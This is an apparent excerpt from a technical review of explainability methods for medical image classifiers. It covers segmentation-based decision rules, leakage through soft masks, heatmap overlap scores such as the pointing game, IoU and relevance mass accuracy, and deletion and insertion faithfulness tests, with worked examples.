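To compute AUROC, Hooper and colleagues also need a score that ranks the images. For a positive image they average the pixel probabilities at or above 0.5, and for a negative image those below 0.5. A patch of 100 pixels at 0.9 therefore scores higher than a patch of 10,000 pixels at 0.6. For a negative image, the score comes almost entirely from pixels that the thresholded mask shows as blank. A reader who has only that mask can check the yes-or-no label but not the score.

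### Why pixel labels separate the classes better

Hooper and colleagues also prove a result about how far apart the positive and negative classes are. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of a pixel's value when that pixel is normal or abnormal, and $Q_0$ and $Q_1$ its distributions when the whole image is negative or positive. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero if they are identical. The result is

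$$D(P_0\,\|\,P_1)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\lambda}\,D(Q_0\,\|\,Q_1), \qquad \lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{pixel abnormal})}{\Pr(\text{image positive})}.$$

The proof uses the fact that a positive image is mostly normal tissue. A pixel in a positive image is abnormal with probability $\lambda$, so $Q_1 = \lambda P_1 + (1-\lambda)P_0$. Every pixel in a negative image is normal, so $Q_0 = P_0$. Divergence is convex, so mixing $P_0$ into $P_1$ reduces the divergence from $P_0$ to at most $\lambda$ times its original value: $D(P_0\|Q_1) \le \lambda D(P_0\|P_1)$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives the result.

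For example, suppose normal pixels are bright 10% of the time and abnormal pixels 90% of the time, and a pneumothorax covers 2% of a positive X-ray. The divergence between normal and abnormal pixels is 2.54 bits. In a positive X-ray 11.6% of all pixels are bright, against 10% in a negative one, so the divergence between pixels from positive and negative X-rays is only 0.0019 bits. The first divergence is over 1,000 times the second, while the theorem guarantees a ratio of at least 50.

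This is a reason to expect that a network can learn from fewer images when it has pixel labels, especially if the finding is small. The proof does not apply to chest tubes, because it assumes that normal pixels have the same distribution in positive and negative images, and a tube that appears mainly in positive images breaks that assumption. Hooper and colleagues rely instead on the mutual information argument of Saab and colleagues for robustness.

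Masks also provide more labels per image. To separate the two effects, Hooper and colleagues generated images of 16 coloured squares, in which the task was to detect a navy blue one. Labelling one pixel in each square worked better than one label per image, and labelling all 12,544 pixels worked better still, so both effects contribute.

### How much the rule gained

The three medical datasets were CANDID, ISIC and SPINE (CT scans of the neck). The gains below are the rule's improvements in mean test AUROC over an ordinary classifier.

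| Dataset | Task | Images or scans | Gain with a tenth of the training data | Gain with all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANDID | Pneumothorax | 19,237 | 10.0% | 2.6% |
| ISIC | Melanoma | 2,750 | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| SPINE | Neck fracture | 2,018 | 2.8% | 6.1% |

These percentages are almost certainly relative. Hooper and colleagues don't state the AUROCs behind these six gains in their text, but they do for two other gains. They describe a rise from 0.74 to 0.86 as 16.2%, and a rise in robust AUROC from 0.58 to 0.84 as 44.8%. Both percentages are the difference divided by the starting value. A 10.0% gain on an AUROC of 0.80, for instance, would bring it to 0.88, not 0.90.

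With all the training data, the gains were larger for smaller targets, as the theorem suggests. The target takes up 0.6% of the image on average in SPINE, which gained most, and 26.3% in ISIC, which gained least. With a tenth of the data, SPINE gained least, which the theorem does not explain. About 120 scans may have been too few for either kind of network.

Segmentation networks are often larger than classifiers, which could have given them an advantage. Hooper and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the same backbone, the part that extracts image features, in both networks. The rule still scored 0.91 against the classifier's 0.80 on CANDID, 0.67 against 0.56 on ISIC and 0.62 against 0.60 on SPINE. Giving the classifier a larger backbone than the segmentation network's raised its score by only 0.02 on CANDID and 0.03 on ISIC.

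Hooper and colleagues also trained replacements for the rule, with the segmentation network frozen. Some took the predicted mask as input, and these ranged from a single layer to a full image classifier. Others took the segmentation network's internal features. Editing the mask would not change the label these produce, so they are closer to a network with two outputs. The replacements that used the mask generally did better. The single layer and the full classifier performed about as well as the rule, and Hooper and colleagues recommend the rule because it needs no training and anyone can follow it.

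The rule also had a higher mean AUROC than a network with two outputs, on every dataset and with both amounts of data. That network learned from the same masks, so the masks alone do not explain the rule's advantage. But the comparison may have favoured the rule, because Hooper and colleagues chose the best of several designs for the segmentation networks and list only one for the two-output network.

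The evidence on robustness is harder to attribute to the connection between mask and label. The robust AUROCs on CANDID compare the rule with an ordinary classifier, and these models differ both in their training annotation and in how they compute the label. Experiments on generated images have the same limitation. The task was to find a navy blue circle, and the rule held up better than the classifier when a large pink square accompanied the circle in training but not in testing. A robust AUROC for the two-output network would help to separate the effects of the two differences.

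Hooper and colleagues make the fairly modest claim that the mask aids interpretability by giving the user a location to check, which heatmaps often don't do reliably. They argue that this matters more for a hard-to-find fracture than for an obvious skin lesion. They leave it to future studies to measure how much radiologists benefit.

The masks also made it possible to check whether a correct label came with a correct location. Recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, was 0.87 on CANDID and fell only to 0.85 when the mask also had to mark the correct region. On SPINE it fell from 0.74 to 0.55, so for about a quarter of the fractures that the model detected, a mask in the wrong place had produced the correct label. Even a correct SPINE mask locates the fracture only coarsely, because the training masks covered the whole fractured vertebra rather than the fracture line.

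### A second network that receives only the map

A counting rule is too simple when the diagnosis depends on how several tissues are arranged. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) used two networks for three-dimensional retinal scans. The segmentation network assigns each point to one of 15 classes, which cover anatomy, disease and image artefacts. The classification network receives only this tissue map, and it recommends one of four levels of referral urgency and gives probabilities for ten diagnoses.

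On 997 patients, the system made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists working from the same scans. A single network that predicted the referral directly from the scan also had a 5.5% error rate. Making the system base its decision on a tissue map therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

A change of scanner served as an unplanned mask-editing test. On scans of 116 patients from another manufacturer's device, the segmentation network drew retinal layers that weren't there, and 54 of the referrals (46.6%) were wrong. De Fauw and colleagues then retrained the segmentation network with 152 annotated scans from the new device and left the classification network unchanged. Wrong referrals for the same patients fell to 4 (3.4%). At least 50 patients therefore received a different referral, and only the segmentation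 maps could have caused the change.

De Fauw and colleagues say that clinicians can inspect the map for potential insight into the decision and reject a referral when the map is obviously wrong. But the map does not show which tissue led to the referral, because the second network is also a deep network. To find out, a clinician would have to edit the map, for instance by relabelling a pocket of fluid as healthy tissue, and run the second network again.

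In the published system, five segmentation networks each produce a map, five classification networks process each map, and the system averages the 25 results. If a clinician edits the fluid in one map, only five of the 25 results can change, so an unchanged referral doesn't prove that the fluid was irrelevant.

### From the image to the mask

With a fixed rule or a mask-only classifier, we know which mask produced the label, but not which evidence in the image produced the mask. De Fauw and colleagues designed their segmentation network so that each pixel of its output can depend on the whole input, a stack of nine neighbouring slices. The network could therefore label a region as fluid because of something elsewhere in the stack. Similarly, a network might draw a pneumothorax mask because it has detected a tube. If an X-ray shows a pneumothorax but no tube, that network may leave the mask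 empty, and the rule will then give the wrong diagnosis even though it works as intended. Finding out what the mask depends on requires separate tests of the segmentation model.

### Information hidden in soft values

A predicted mask usually begins as a soft mask, which gives each pixel a probability. A hard mask reduces each probability to a yes or no. If the second stage receives the soft mask but the software displays the hard one, the second stage can use differences in probability that the viewer can't see.

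Researchers have studied this problem mainly in concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of named properties and then compute the label from those predictions. They call it leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c),$$

where $y$ is the label, $c$ the hard values and $\hat c$ the soft ones. It is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hard values are known and that the soft values then remove. Suppose a set of X-rays all have the same hard mask, and half come from patients with a pneumothorax. If the marked pixels have a probability of 0.9 in those patients and 0.6 in the others, the hard mask leaves one bit of uncertainty and the soft mask removes all of it. The leakage is one bit.

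The formula does not show where that bit came from. The higher probability might reflect a tube or a clearer view of the collapsed lung, which a doctor would accept as evidence. A leakage score therefore shows that a hard mask is an incomplete explanation, but showing that the extra information is spurious requires a test with and without the tube.

Training the two stages separately does not prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it even when the first stage had been trained before anyone considered the final task, and even when the concepts were irrelevant to that task. The advantage of soft values over hard ones grew with the number of random concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) gives a geometric explanation, in which computing soft values projects the input onto fewer dimensions but preserves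 some of its structure. A soft mask has a value for every pixel, so it may be able to leak a lot of information, although neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

The trained replacements for Hooper and colleagues' rule received soft masks, but the best only matched the rule. This is mild evidence that leakage added little to ordinary accuracy there. De Fauw and colleagues gave their second network hard tissue classes, which rules out this kind of leakage. For diagnoses that need more than one class per pixel, they suggest adding continuous values such as the degree of inflammation, which would make leakage possible again.

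Designers may also add a bypass, a direct connection from the image to the label stage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts bypasses as a source of leakage, but notes that restricting the label stage to the named concepts can substantially reduce its performance. Designers are most tempted to add a bypass when the intermediate values omit something the task needs. This was evidently not a problem for the retinal referrals.

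### Information in the outline of a crop

A thresholded mask still contains information in its size and shape. When a system blacks out everything outside a mask and classifies the rest, the border of the black area is part of the classifier's input. For example, if a lung segmentation model tends to leave out areas that fluid has turned white, the classifier could detect the fluid from the missing piece of lung.

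Sourget and colleagues tested the effect of mask size on photographs of the eye. They trained a classifier to detect glaucoma from images cropped to the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When they enlarged the test crops for only one class, by the smallest amount they tried, AUROC rose from 0.78 to 1.0, which means the classifier could separate the classes perfectly by a difference the researchers had introduced. A larger crop also reveals a ring of surrounding tissue, so the result does not completely isolate the effect of the outline.

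Cropping to a box removes the information in the outline's shape. Classifiers trained and tested on boxes around the disc had an AUROC of 0.64, against 0.78 with exact outlines. Some of the difference may come from the outline, though the box also adds background that could make the task harder. A cleaner test would swap two patients' outlines while changing the tissue inside them as little as possible.

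Outlines matter most when the second stage measures them. In *Evidence-Guided Selection of Retinal Vessel Segmentation Pipelines*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) converted masks of blood vessels in 45 retinal photographs into 11 measurements, based on features such as vessel width and branching, then used these to classify the photographs. When they altered the masks in a controlled way, small local errors could lead to larger errors in the measurements. Stabilising the calculations made five of the measurements less sensitive to such errors.

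The usual overlap scores may not reveal such errors. Yan and colleagues compare two photographs whose masks score almost the same for overlap with the reference (0.742 and 0.741). In one, most of the errors lie along the edges of vessels whose centrelines are largely intact. In the other, the mask misses thin vessels across the outer retina, so a classifier that uses vessel branching would receive a seriously incomplete input.

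## Scoring how well a heatmap overlaps an annotated region

Researchers score heatmaps much as they score predicted masks, by comparing them with a reference region. The score measures localisation and not necessarily faithfulness, as the chest drain example showed.

### Computing the overlap

The pointing game looks only at the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to test whether a heatmap picks out the right object in a crowded scene. If the pixel lies inside the reference region $R$ it is a hit, otherwise a miss, and

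$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

They compute this for each category of object and then average over the categories.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares two areas, so the heatmap first has to become a yes-or-no mask. Let $H_p$ be the heatmap's score at pixel $p$. A researcher chooses a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 and keeps the set $B_t$ of pixels that score at least $t$ times the maximum. Then

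$$\mathrm{IoU}(t) = \frac{|B_t \cap R|}{|B_t \cup R|},$$

which equals 1 only if the mask matches the reference region exactly.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, object that a classifier may rely on only part of an object, in which case a faithful heatmap shouldn't cover all of it. They propose two scores that do not demand full coverage. Relevance mass accuracy (RMA) is the share of the heatmap's total that lies inside the region:

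$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} H_p}{\sum_{p} H_p}.$$

Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the heatmap's K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the annotated region, where K is the number of pixels in that region.

RMA only makes sense if no pixel has a negative score. If the region's scores sum to 3 and the rest of the image's sum to −1, the ratio is 1.5, which can't be a share of the total. Heatmap methods often produce negative scores, and a separate score for each colour channel, so researchers have to choose how to reduce these to one non-negative number per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways and reported the best for each method.

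The two heatmaps of the lesion and the tube score as follows when the reference region is the lesion.

| Score | Heatmap A | Heatmap B |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Miss |
| RMA | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| IoU, threshold at half the maximum | 1.0 | 0 |
| IoU, threshold at a tenth of the maximum | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Heatmap B correctly shows that this classifier relies mostly on the tube, but A scores better on every row except the last. At half the maximum, B keeps only the five tube pixels, none of which belong to the lesion. At a tenth of the maximum, both heatmaps keep all 15 lesion and tube pixels, so their masks are identical and overlap can't distinguish the right explanation from the wrong one. The scores work as designed, since A marks the lesion better. If the annotator had outlined the tube instead, B's RMA would be 0.8 and A's would be 0.1.

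### What raises a score

Large regions are easy to hit by chance. A heatmap that spreads its score evenly over the image has an RMA equal to the region's share of the image, and a pixel picked at random has the same probability of landing in the region. Both values are 0.1 for the lesion and 0.6 for a dog that fills 60% of a photograph.

This makes published figures hard to interpret. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduced the energy-based pointing game, reports that more than 60% of its heatmaps' total fell inside the object's bounding box. For the same method, *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) measured 51% on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, and *IS-CAM* (2020) measured 43% on 2,000. In the *IS-CAM* test, six methods applied to the same network all scored between 42.4% and 43.2%, so the choice of test mattered far more than the choice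 of method. Readers can't tell how much of a 43% score is due to the heatmaps unless they know how much of the image the boxes cover on average.

Scoring against bounding boxes also counts some background as a success. The tolerance margin in the original pointing game has the same effect. Zhang and colleagues expanded each reference region by 15 pixels to make the comparison fair to very coarse heatmaps. If the margin applies on every side, a 20 by 20 pixel object becomes a 50 by 50 pixel target, with more than six times the area.

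Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, which helps any heatmap that leans towards the centre. In the 2016 experiments, always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.5% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method, scored 68.1% with one of the networks. On the more crowded photographs of the COCO collection, pointing at the centre scored only 27.7%. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results for a difficult subset, in which the target covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. On the difficult subset of PASCAL VOC, the centre's score fell to 42.6%. The networks are old, but *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes both versions of the pointing game as widely used.

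The choice of threshold can favour one method over another. Some methods extend CAM by spreading its heatmap over more of the object. At a fixed threshold, usually 20% of the heatmap's maximum, this enlarges the box drawn around the remaining pixels, which can raise the score. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found that most of that advantage disappeared when they used each method's best threshold. They recommend scores that don't depend on a fixed threshold. For masks, one such score is the area under the curve of precision (the share of marked pixels that belong to the object) against recall (the share of the object's pixels that are marked) across all thresholds. For boxes, researchers can report accuracy at each method's best threshold.

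A score is much more informative when compared with a few baselines. The region's average share of the image shows what a uniform heatmap would score, and a blob in the centre shows how much the objects' usual position helps. In medical images, findings may usually appear away from the centre, so the average of all training annotations is a stricter baseline. Applying the same heatmap method to a network with random weights shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training. Scoring a second group of annotators or a trained segmentation model shows how high a score is realistic.

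### Chest X-rays

CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays with expert outlines, comes from a 2022 study that compared heatmaps with radiologists. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten findings on a test set of 668 X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, which provided human scores for IoU and the pointing game. The researchers ran seven heatmap methods on classifiers trained with image labels, averaging predictions and heatmaps over several networks.

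Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heatmap methods, but its IoU was on average 24% lower than the radiologists' and its pointing accuracy 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where IoU was 76% lower. Heatmaps did worse on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. But Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists on two of the ten findings. The radiologists also disagreed about borders. Their best average IoU against the reference outlines was 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so an IoU of 1.0 is not a realistic target here.

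The results for support devices, a category that includes chest tubes, are the most puzzling. The classifier recognised them very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the heatmap's highest point lay on a device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with over 90% for the radiologists' chosen points. The heatmap's IoU was 0.163. Its low resolution may be part of the reason. On an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid covers about 20,000 pixels, so the heatmap can't trace a thin tube even if the classifier relies on nothing else. The classifier may also recognise patients with devices partly from other things in the image.

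Overlap scores cannot show whether the classifier or the heatmap is at fault. The researchers point out that overlap can be poor because the classifier relies on the wrong thing and the heatmap shows this faithfully, because the classifier is sound but the heatmap is unfaithful, or because both are at fault. They conclude that heatmaps should not be used to judge which parts of an image a model uses. Good overlap is ambiguous too, because heatmap A scores well on a classifier that relies mostly on the tube.

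Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on two larger collections: 10,675 X-rays from the SIIM-ACR pneumothorax set, annotated with masks, and a set of 14,863 X-rays for detecting pneumonia, annotated with boxes. They scored each heatmap by the area under its precision-recall curve, which does not require choosing a threshold. For comparison, they trained a segmentation network on the pneumothorax masks and a detector on the pneumonia boxes.

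| What marks the finding | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring heatmap method (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of all training annotations | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Highest-scoring heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to localise | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The average annotation is the same for every patient, whatever the X-ray shows. XRAI, which scores whole regions rather than single pixels, was the only method to beat it significantly on either dataset. Grad-CAM, which performed best in the 2022 comparison, did not significantly beat it on either one.

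Arun and colleagues also ran a basic check of whether the heatmaps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random values, layer by layer, and measured how much each heatmap changed. A method passed if its final heatmap was less like the original than the heatmaps of two different X-rays usually are to each other. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI, which localised best, was among the methods that failed, and it failed on both. This failure may be less serious than it looks, because XRAI builds its heatmap from regions of the image, and the image's contours may keep the heatmaps similar even when the weights change. Its heatmaps also localised better with trained weights than with random ones, so the weights made some difference.

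The pneumothorax scores are weak evidence of what the classifiers relied on. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have used chest tubes, which can lie mostly outside the annotated region. Saab and colleagues trained an image-label classifier on the same collection, and it seems to have relied heavily on tubes. If Arun and colleagues' classifiers relied on them as heavily, faithful heatmaps would have scored badly against the pneumothorax masks. Some of the gap between 0.224 and 0.404 may therefore be due to the classifier's use of tubes.

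The cause of the gap hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where the pneumothorax is. Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation model whenever localisation is the goal, and their results support this, although training such a model requires boxes or masks that the heatmaps don't need. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* later reported similar evidence from three-dimensional scans. A radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM heatmaps without knowing which model had produced them. He judged that 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion and that none accurately marked the lesion's core.

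### Heatmaps as rough masks

Some researchers want to locate a region in an image but have only image-level labels to train on. In weakly supervised localisation, they train a classifier on those labels and turn its heatmap into a box or mask. In weakly supervised segmentation, they usually then train a segmentation model on these masks. Overlap is the right score for both tasks because the aim is to locate the region, not to explain the model.

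Choe and colleagues prove that the task can be impossible even for a perfect learner. They treat an image as a set of patches, each showing some cue, such as a duck's head, its feet or the water around it. Suppose the learner knows exactly how likely the label "duck" is given each cue. Marking every patch above some threshold recovers the duck only if

$$P(\text{duck} \mid \text{object cue}) \;\ge\; P(\text{duck} \mid \text{background cue})$$

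for every pair of an object cue and a background cue. Say the probabilities are 95% for a head, 60% for water and 40% for feet. A threshold of 70% marks the head alone, 50% adds the water, and 30% adds the feet as well. No threshold marks the head and feet without the water. A heatmap of these probabilities would be entirely correct about how strongly each patch goes with the label, and it would still be a bad outline of a duck.

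Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, observe that image labels alone can't separate trains from rails if the two always appear together. A 2021 paper on weakly supervised segmentation, *Railroad is not a Train*, is named after this problem. If a classifier recognises trains partly by the rails, a heatmap that marks the rails accurately shows what the classifier relies on, even though it is wrong as a mask of the train.

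Kolesnikov and Lampert improve the mask by clustering the patterns that the system marks for a class, asking a person which clusters are distractors, and suppressing those. This takes very little annotation. But suppressing the rails in the output doesn't by itself stop the classifier from relying on them, so the improved mask may be a worse explanation of the classifier's decision. Choe and colleagues instead suggest adding training images of water without ducks and of ducks with visible feet. That would weaken the link between water and the label, so it could change what the classifier relies on as well as where the heatmap falls.

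Progress on the task was smaller than published results suggested. Between 2016 and 2019, the best reported accuracy for naming and locating the object rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Choe and colleagues retested CAM and five later methods on three datasets with three network designs. They tuned each method on the same annotated images and scored only localisation. CAM averaged 63.8, the best later method averaged 64.0, and a blob placed in the centre of every image averaged 52.3. The published gains came partly from fixed thresholds and partly from tuning on different amounts of location data.

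A simple network trained directly on the images that the other methods had used only for tuning, between five and ten per class, averaged 75.7. Most of its lead came from the bird dataset, where every training image shows the same kind of object. On ImageNet it beat CAM by only 66.3 to 63.5. Even so, a researcher with a few boxes or masks to spare will probably locate objects better by training on them than by refining a heatmap.

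*Rethinking Explainer Trust*, a 2025 position paper by Somani and Prasad, argues that explanations should not be treated as substitute masks, because heatmaps are meant to show what was decisive for a classifier, while a segmentation model needs the whole object. Somani and Prasad applied nine methods to one fixed classifier and found that the methods often marked different places. On PASCAL VOC, the IoU between heatmaps from Grad-CAM and LIME, a method that perturbs patches of the image and observes the output, was often below 0.4.

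Their measurements also show how much an overlap score depends on its settings. They report that Grad-CAM covered 50% to 60% of the object on PASCAL VOC, and elsewhere that its IoU on the same dataset was 0.70. For the same pair of masks, IoU can't exceed coverage, because the union of the masks is at least as large as the object. The two figures must therefore come from different thresholds or different reference masks. They measured coverage against masks from SAM2, a successor to the Segment Anything Model, and took SAM2's prompts from the heatmaps themselves. A heatmap on the rails could lead SAM2 to outline the rails, and would then score well against that outline.

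Occlusion maps had an IoU of 0.44 on PASCAL VOC, compared with 0.70 for Grad-CAM. On underwater photographs, occlusion scored higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.55. Neither ranking shows which method better identifies what the classifier relies on.

Somani and Prasad prefer to use heatmaps as hints rather than as masks. They merged several heatmaps to mark roughly where the object was, and SAM2 used this to draw the outline. The masks reached an average IoU of 78.4% on PASCAL VOC, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full annotations. They credit this to SAM2's ability to correct and extend poor cues, which it learned from over a billion masks.

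### The case for overlap scores

Once the images are annotated, calculating overlap scores takes only one heatmap per image and some arithmetic. Overlap scoring also leaves the model and the image unchanged, an advantage that Arras and colleagues point out. Deletion scores, by contrast, require running the model on images with missing pixels, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

A low score is a good reason to investigate a classifier, because it can reveal that the model relies on something outside the annotated region. Zhang and colleagues (2016) show failures in which the heatmap for a sink falls on the faucet and the heatmap for skis falls on the ski poles. The pointing game counts both as misses. The first suggests that the classifier recognises sinks by their faucets, which someone can check by editing the faucet out of the photograph. In the lesion example, heatmap B's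 RMA of 0.2 would prompt a similar check and lead to the tube. Heatmap A's RMA of 0.9 would not prompt a check, so a high score is a poor reason to stop investigating.

Overlap is also the correct measure when the user wants to locate the finding, because a mark in the right place is then useful whatever the classifier relied on. A radiologist who wants help spotting a small nodule needs the heatmap's peak to land on it, which the pointing game measures. If the radiologist wants to know how large the nodule is, the outline must be right too, and IoU measures that.

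Overlap can also measure faithfulness, but only if nothing outside the reference region influences the model's output. Researchers can come close to meeting this condition with artificial images whose backgrounds carry no information about the answer, but they can seldom guarantee it in real photographs and X-rays.

### Overlap under the name of faithfulness

Many papers nevertheless infer reliability from overlap without comment. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* argues that a dependable heatmap can be expected to overlap with the target object, and so treats the share of the heatmap inside the box as a sign of reliability. This holds for a classifier that relies on the object, but if the classifier relies on the rails, a dependable heatmap will score low.

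The terms merge more completely in the work of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SL-CBM*. Their concept bottleneck model produces a heatmap for each concept, such as "horn", and for each class. They call the property they want "locality faithfulness". For a class, they define it by multiplying the image $x$ by the heatmap $S$ and running the model $h$ again:

$$h(x \odot S) = h(x) = \text{the true class}.$$

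The first equality requires the highlighted parts to be enough to preserve the model's prediction. The second requires that prediction to be correct, which has nothing to do with how well the heatmap explains it. Under this definition, no heatmap of a wrong prediction can be faithful, although people often most want explanations of errors.

When annotations are available, however, Zhang and colleagues measure locality faithfulness by IoU and related overlap scores, without running the model on the masked image. They also weight these scores by classification accuracy, so a model's faithfulness score can rise because it gets more labels right, even if its heatmaps stay the same. For data without annotations, they use scores closer to their definition, such as average gain, which measures how much the model's confidence rises when it is given only the part of the image that the heatmap highlights.

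The paper's main table reports both kinds of score under one heading, but a different model does better on each. On a dataset of about 26,000 images with outlined attributes, an earlier concept model's heatmaps matched the annotators' outlines slightly better, with a concept-heatmap IoU of 17.1% against 16.2% for SL-CBM. SL-CBM's heatmaps did more to raise the model's own confidence, with an average gain of 13.4% against 10.5%.

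## Testing reliance by removing and restoring parts of the image

Removal tests compare a heatmap with the model's behaviour rather than with the annotator's outline used in overlap scores. The tester covers the parts of the image that the heatmap ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far its output falls.

### Deletion, insertion and IROF

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, defined the deletion and insertion scores, which are still widely used. They wanted scores that do not penalise a heatmap for marking the road when a classifier relies partly on it to recognise a car.

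The deletion score takes four steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their heatmap scores.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with a constant value, run the model and record its probability for the class.
3. Continue down the ranking until the whole image is gone.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and compute the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, if the heatmap ranks the pixels the model relies on first, the class probability drops early, so a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better.

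With $n$ equal steps, and $f(x_k)$ as the output after step $k$, the trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x_{k-1})+f(x_k)}{2}.$$

IROF (iterative removal of features) removes whole regions of an image because neighbouring pixels tend to carry the same information. In *IROF* (2020), an algorithm divides the image into segments, and the tester replaces them with the dataset's average colour, starting with the most relevant. The tester plots the model's output as segments are replaced, divided by its original output. The score is the area over this curve, so higher is better.

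In the example of the lesion and the tube, the classifier's output is 1.0 with both visible, 0.8 with only the tube and 0.2 with only the lesion. The background has no effect, so deletion needs only two equal steps, one for each region. Heatmap A ranks the lesion first, so deletion lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0, and the area under the curve is (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65. Heatmap B ranks the tube first, so the output falls from 1.0 to 0.2 to 0, and the area is (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35.

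| Score | Better | Heatmap A | Heatmap B | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Lower | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| IROF | Higher | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

B has the best result on all three scores, the reverse of the overlap ranking. A does worse than a random order, despite its relevance mass accuracy of 0.9.

All three scores depend only on the heatmap's ranking of pixels, not on their values. Suppose a third heatmap gave 60% of its total to the lesion and 40% to the tube. The tube has half as many pixels, so each tube pixel would still have a higher value than each lesion pixel (8% against 6%), and deletion would remove the tube first. This heatmap would get the same 0.35 as B, though it badly understates the tube's share. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such ranking-based measures from those that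 compare the heatmap's values with the size of each drop.

### Choices that change the result

In a real image, something has to replace a covered region, and the model responds to the replacement too, whereas covering a region in the example only subtracts its contribution. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that a classifier can mistake an oval patch of image on a plain canvas for a balloon. They use a blurred canvas for insertion because it has fewer sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. They also report that the blurred canvas raises every method's insertion score, so scores from different canvases aren't comparable.

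Filling the gap with black is a particularly poor choice for a chest X-ray. Air looks dark on an X-ray, and a pneumothorax is air outside the lung, so a black patch could add evidence for the diagnosis. Inpainting, in which another model fills the gap with plausible content, avoids this problem. But if both ends of a chest tube are still visible, the inpainting model may draw the missing part back in. The test would then show little reliance on the tube because the tube would still be in the image.

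The results also depend on the size of the removed pieces. Changing single pixels can sharply alter a network's output, even when those pixels carry no meaningful evidence. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) points out that a heatmap that highlights a few such pixels may score very well on deletion but badly on IROF, while one that highlights the right regions may do the reverse.

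Step size changes the deletion score even when the ranking is the same. If each region's contribution in the example fades evenly as its pixels are deleted, deleting all 100 pixels one by one gives 0.11 for heatmap A and 0.04 for B, instead of 0.65 and 0.35. The scores are lower because the output is zero for the last 85 steps. A deletion score of 0.11 therefore can't be judged good or bad without comparing it to the score for a random ranking of the same image's pixels.

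Testers can also remove the lowest-ranked parts first, and a good heatmap then keeps the output high for as long as possible. With the same fill, this produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion, which removes the highest-ranked parts first, because its early steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas far from it. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion. A researcher who reports only one of the two scores may therefore favour one style of heatmap.

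Redundant evidence is a harder problem because no choice of fill solves it. A different classifier might output 1.0 whenever either the lesion or the tube is visible. Covering only one of them would not change the output, so a test that removes one part at a time would find no reliance on either. Deletion eventually removes both, but it gives heatmaps A and B the same score of 0.75, as does insertion.

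One remedy is to average a region's effect over every possible order of removal, which is the idea behind Shapley values. Each region would get 0.5, because half of the orders remove it last, when its removal lowers the output from 1.0 to 0. The number of orders grows so quickly with the number of regions that testers have to use a sample of them.

### Unfamiliar images and retraining

A photograph with a third of its pixels greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. If the output falls, the model may have lost evidence it relied on, or it may be responding badly to an unfamiliar image.

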